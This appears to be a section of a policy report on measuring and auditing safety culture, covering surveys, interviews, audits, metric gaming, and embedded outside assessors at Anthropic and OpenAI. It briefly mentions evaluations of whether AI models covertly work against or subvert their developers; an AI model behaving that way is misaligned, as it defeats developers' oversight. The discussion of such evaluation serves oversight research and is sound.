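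Interviewers can also ask what happened the last time someone objected, which people cannot describe on a five-point scale. At Network Rail, it appeared from the statistics that some injuries were missing from the records, and interviewees explained how managers had kept them out. But interviews are not anonymous, and frightened people may decline or give cautious answers. At two hours each, including notes, 50 interviews take 100 hours of skilled work. The assessor also has to choose the interviewees, because a company will tend to suggest its most articulate and contented employees.

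### Checking answers against other evidence

Audits deter false answers only if the penalty makes up for the low chance of being caught. Suppose an exaggerated answer is worth $100,000 to a company, auditors check one company in 20 each year, and they spot half of the false answers they examine. The company has a 1 in 40 chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $4 million to outweigh the expected gain. Regulators who cannot impose such a penalty have to check more often.

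Audits also need evidence other than what the organization prepares for the auditor. OSHA's audits of injury logs relied mainly on employers' documents and found few problems, whereas insurance claims at one construction site showed that many injuries were missing from the logs. That site had a single insurance program covering every contractor, which few sites have.

A cheaper approach is to collect several imperfect measures and look for disagreement, such as the gap between official figures and patients' accounts of emergency waits in England, or the unusual ratio of injuries at Network Rail. Disagreement does not show which source is wrong, and definitions often differ for legitimate reasons. Someone also has to investigate the discrepancy, which the rail regulator was slow to do.

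### Changing what the score leads to

A pass mark gives organizations a reason to aim no higher, as English ambulance services did, and removing it removes that reason. The drawback is that the regulator must then use judgment to decide the consequences, which the NRC adopted numerical thresholds to avoid. A company that faces a penalty can also fairly ask what it should have scored. A regulator could keep thresholds for events that are hard to hide, such as reactor shutdowns, and use culture scores only to decide where to look more closely.

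Scoring organizations on whether they act on reports avoids relying on the number of reports, which can be good or bad whether it is high or low. An assessor could draw 20 serious reports at random from a developer's internal channel and ask the people who filed them whether anything changed. Sampling only serious reports would expose a company that inflates its resolution rate with requests for computer access. But someone has to decide which reports are serious. Some concerns are also mistaken, and a company that investigates one and explains why it disagrees has acted properly, even if the person who raised it remains unhappy. The idea is largely untested. None of the rating systems covered here scores organizations this way, though California's SB 53 comes close by requiring monthly updates to the person who reported.

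David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, collected such remedies in *Building Less-Flawed Metrics* (2023). They include using several different measures, keeping some of them secret, choosing some at random, leaving room for human judgment, and sometimes not measuring at all. Manheim stresses that designers should decide what they want to achieve before they pick a number, and should try to exploit a proposed metric before anyone depends on it.

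That last step takes fewer resources than anything else on these lists. If a few hospital managers had spent an afternoon with a draft of Leapfrog's old hand hygiene questions, they would surely have noticed that a written protocol was enough to earn the points. The exercise finds only the tricks its participants can think of. It works best with people who know the job, but they may also be the people the metric will be used to judge.

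### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices, which could make several of these checks possible. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR employee-like access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

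OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded the program did not meet Altman's promise.

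The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | People approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
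| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; a board committee gets the full version |
| What the assessor can disclose about redactions | Whether they occurred and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

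#### What readers lose to redaction

Readers may be unable to check an assessor's findings even when the assessor has a right to publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

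Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its terms were worse, because Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to remove. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but it also makes the public more dependent on the assessor's word.

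METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that could silence its assessors would have been tempted to remove the second conclusion.

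#### Whether assessors could check culture

None of the four assignments at OpenAI is about safety culture. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz likened to contract work. Culture still affects what the four organizations are looking for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model, including how a company responds to concerning behavior, as on the model itself.

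An assessor with employee-like access could test a culture claim fairly directly. If Anthropic reported that it acts on staff's concerns, METR could draw a sample of them, trace what happened to each, and interview the people who raised them. METR already has some practice at this kind of work, having used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of Anthropic's risk report in 2025. A check on culture would also need interviews with ordinary employees chosen at random, because the people who know most about a company's safety work are often the ones responsible for it.

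At OpenAI this would be much harder. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who is afraid of managers is unlikely to accept that condition. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees.

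Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing one employee's mistaken account, but it would also apply if 20 employees told Apollo that they feared retaliation. OpenAI would then have to confirm a damaging claim about itself, or Apollo would have to prove it from records that may not exist. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may not learn what was left out.

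OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators, so the criticism is informed, though a dismissed employee is not neutral.

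*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. This delay protects the public when the finding is a security flaw, but if the finding is that staff are afraid to speak, it could give managers time to work out who complained.

#### Claims that an assessor can test

Companies would also have to make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. "We have a healthy risk culture" is too vague to test, but an assessor could test a statement such as "in the last six months, someone with the power to delay a release answered every written objection to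 it within two weeks."

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims of this kind, though its subject is models that secretly subvert their developers. It also warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An organization could also game a claim about answering objections, for instance by sending prompt but empty replies, so the assessor would need to read some of the replies.

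There are also few assessors. Six people can study only a handful of questions at a company with thousands of staff, and studying culture takes time away from studying the models. Assessors' independence also needs protection. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's team and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to grant more access.

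### Objections to these designs

Secret criteria can be unfair to those being judged, because an organization cannot fix a weakness without knowing what it is. The American program cited over its undefined "environment of inquiry" ran into this problem. Secrecy can also hide a rater's mistakes, because outsiders cannot check how the rater applied the criteria.

A regulator can get most of the benefit by withholding only which questions it will ask this year or whom it will interview, while still publishing every topic and what good practice looks like. Students accept this in exams, where they know the syllabus but not the questions. An organization could still get a poor result through bad luck in the selection, so none should lose a license or an accreditation over a single year's result.

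Cost is a stronger objection to some of these designs than to others. Fully auditing every organization would be wasteful, since most answers are probably accurate, and would burden small developers most. The NRC has just cut its inspections partly for these reasons. With random checks, only a few organizations are inspected, but all of them have to prepare. The nursing homes' payroll system is cheap because it reuses records that employers already had to keep.

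Grote and Weichbrodt raise a deeper objection in *Why regulators should stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead* (2013). Culture consists largely of assumptions and habits that people take for granted, so a regulator cannot order it or easily see it. An organization that has to demonstrate a good culture may learn to show what the regulator wants to see. The regulator then gets compliance, which is useful but is not what it set out to measure. Grote and Weichbrodt would rather regulators worked through safety rules and how organizations manage them.

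Much of the evidence fits this argument. American hospitals, for instance, get near-perfect marks on Leapfrog's culture practices, and an AI developer could easily satisfy several of the European code's examples.

But rules can be gamed too. A company can meet a requirement for an anonymous reporting channel with one that nobody dares to use, and the simplest way to find that out is to ask the staff. Regulators who ignored culture altogether would also miss warnings like the one from Norway's 2017 offshore survey.

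A regulator could follow most of Grote and Weichbrodt's advice and still run a survey if it used the answers to choose which companies to inspect and penalized only what its inspectors found, such as a manager who had punished someone for objecting. APRA uses its survey in Australia in a similar way. Companies would still have some reason to inflate their results, because they would want to avoid inspections, but coaching staff to pass the survey would gain them only a year with less inspection.
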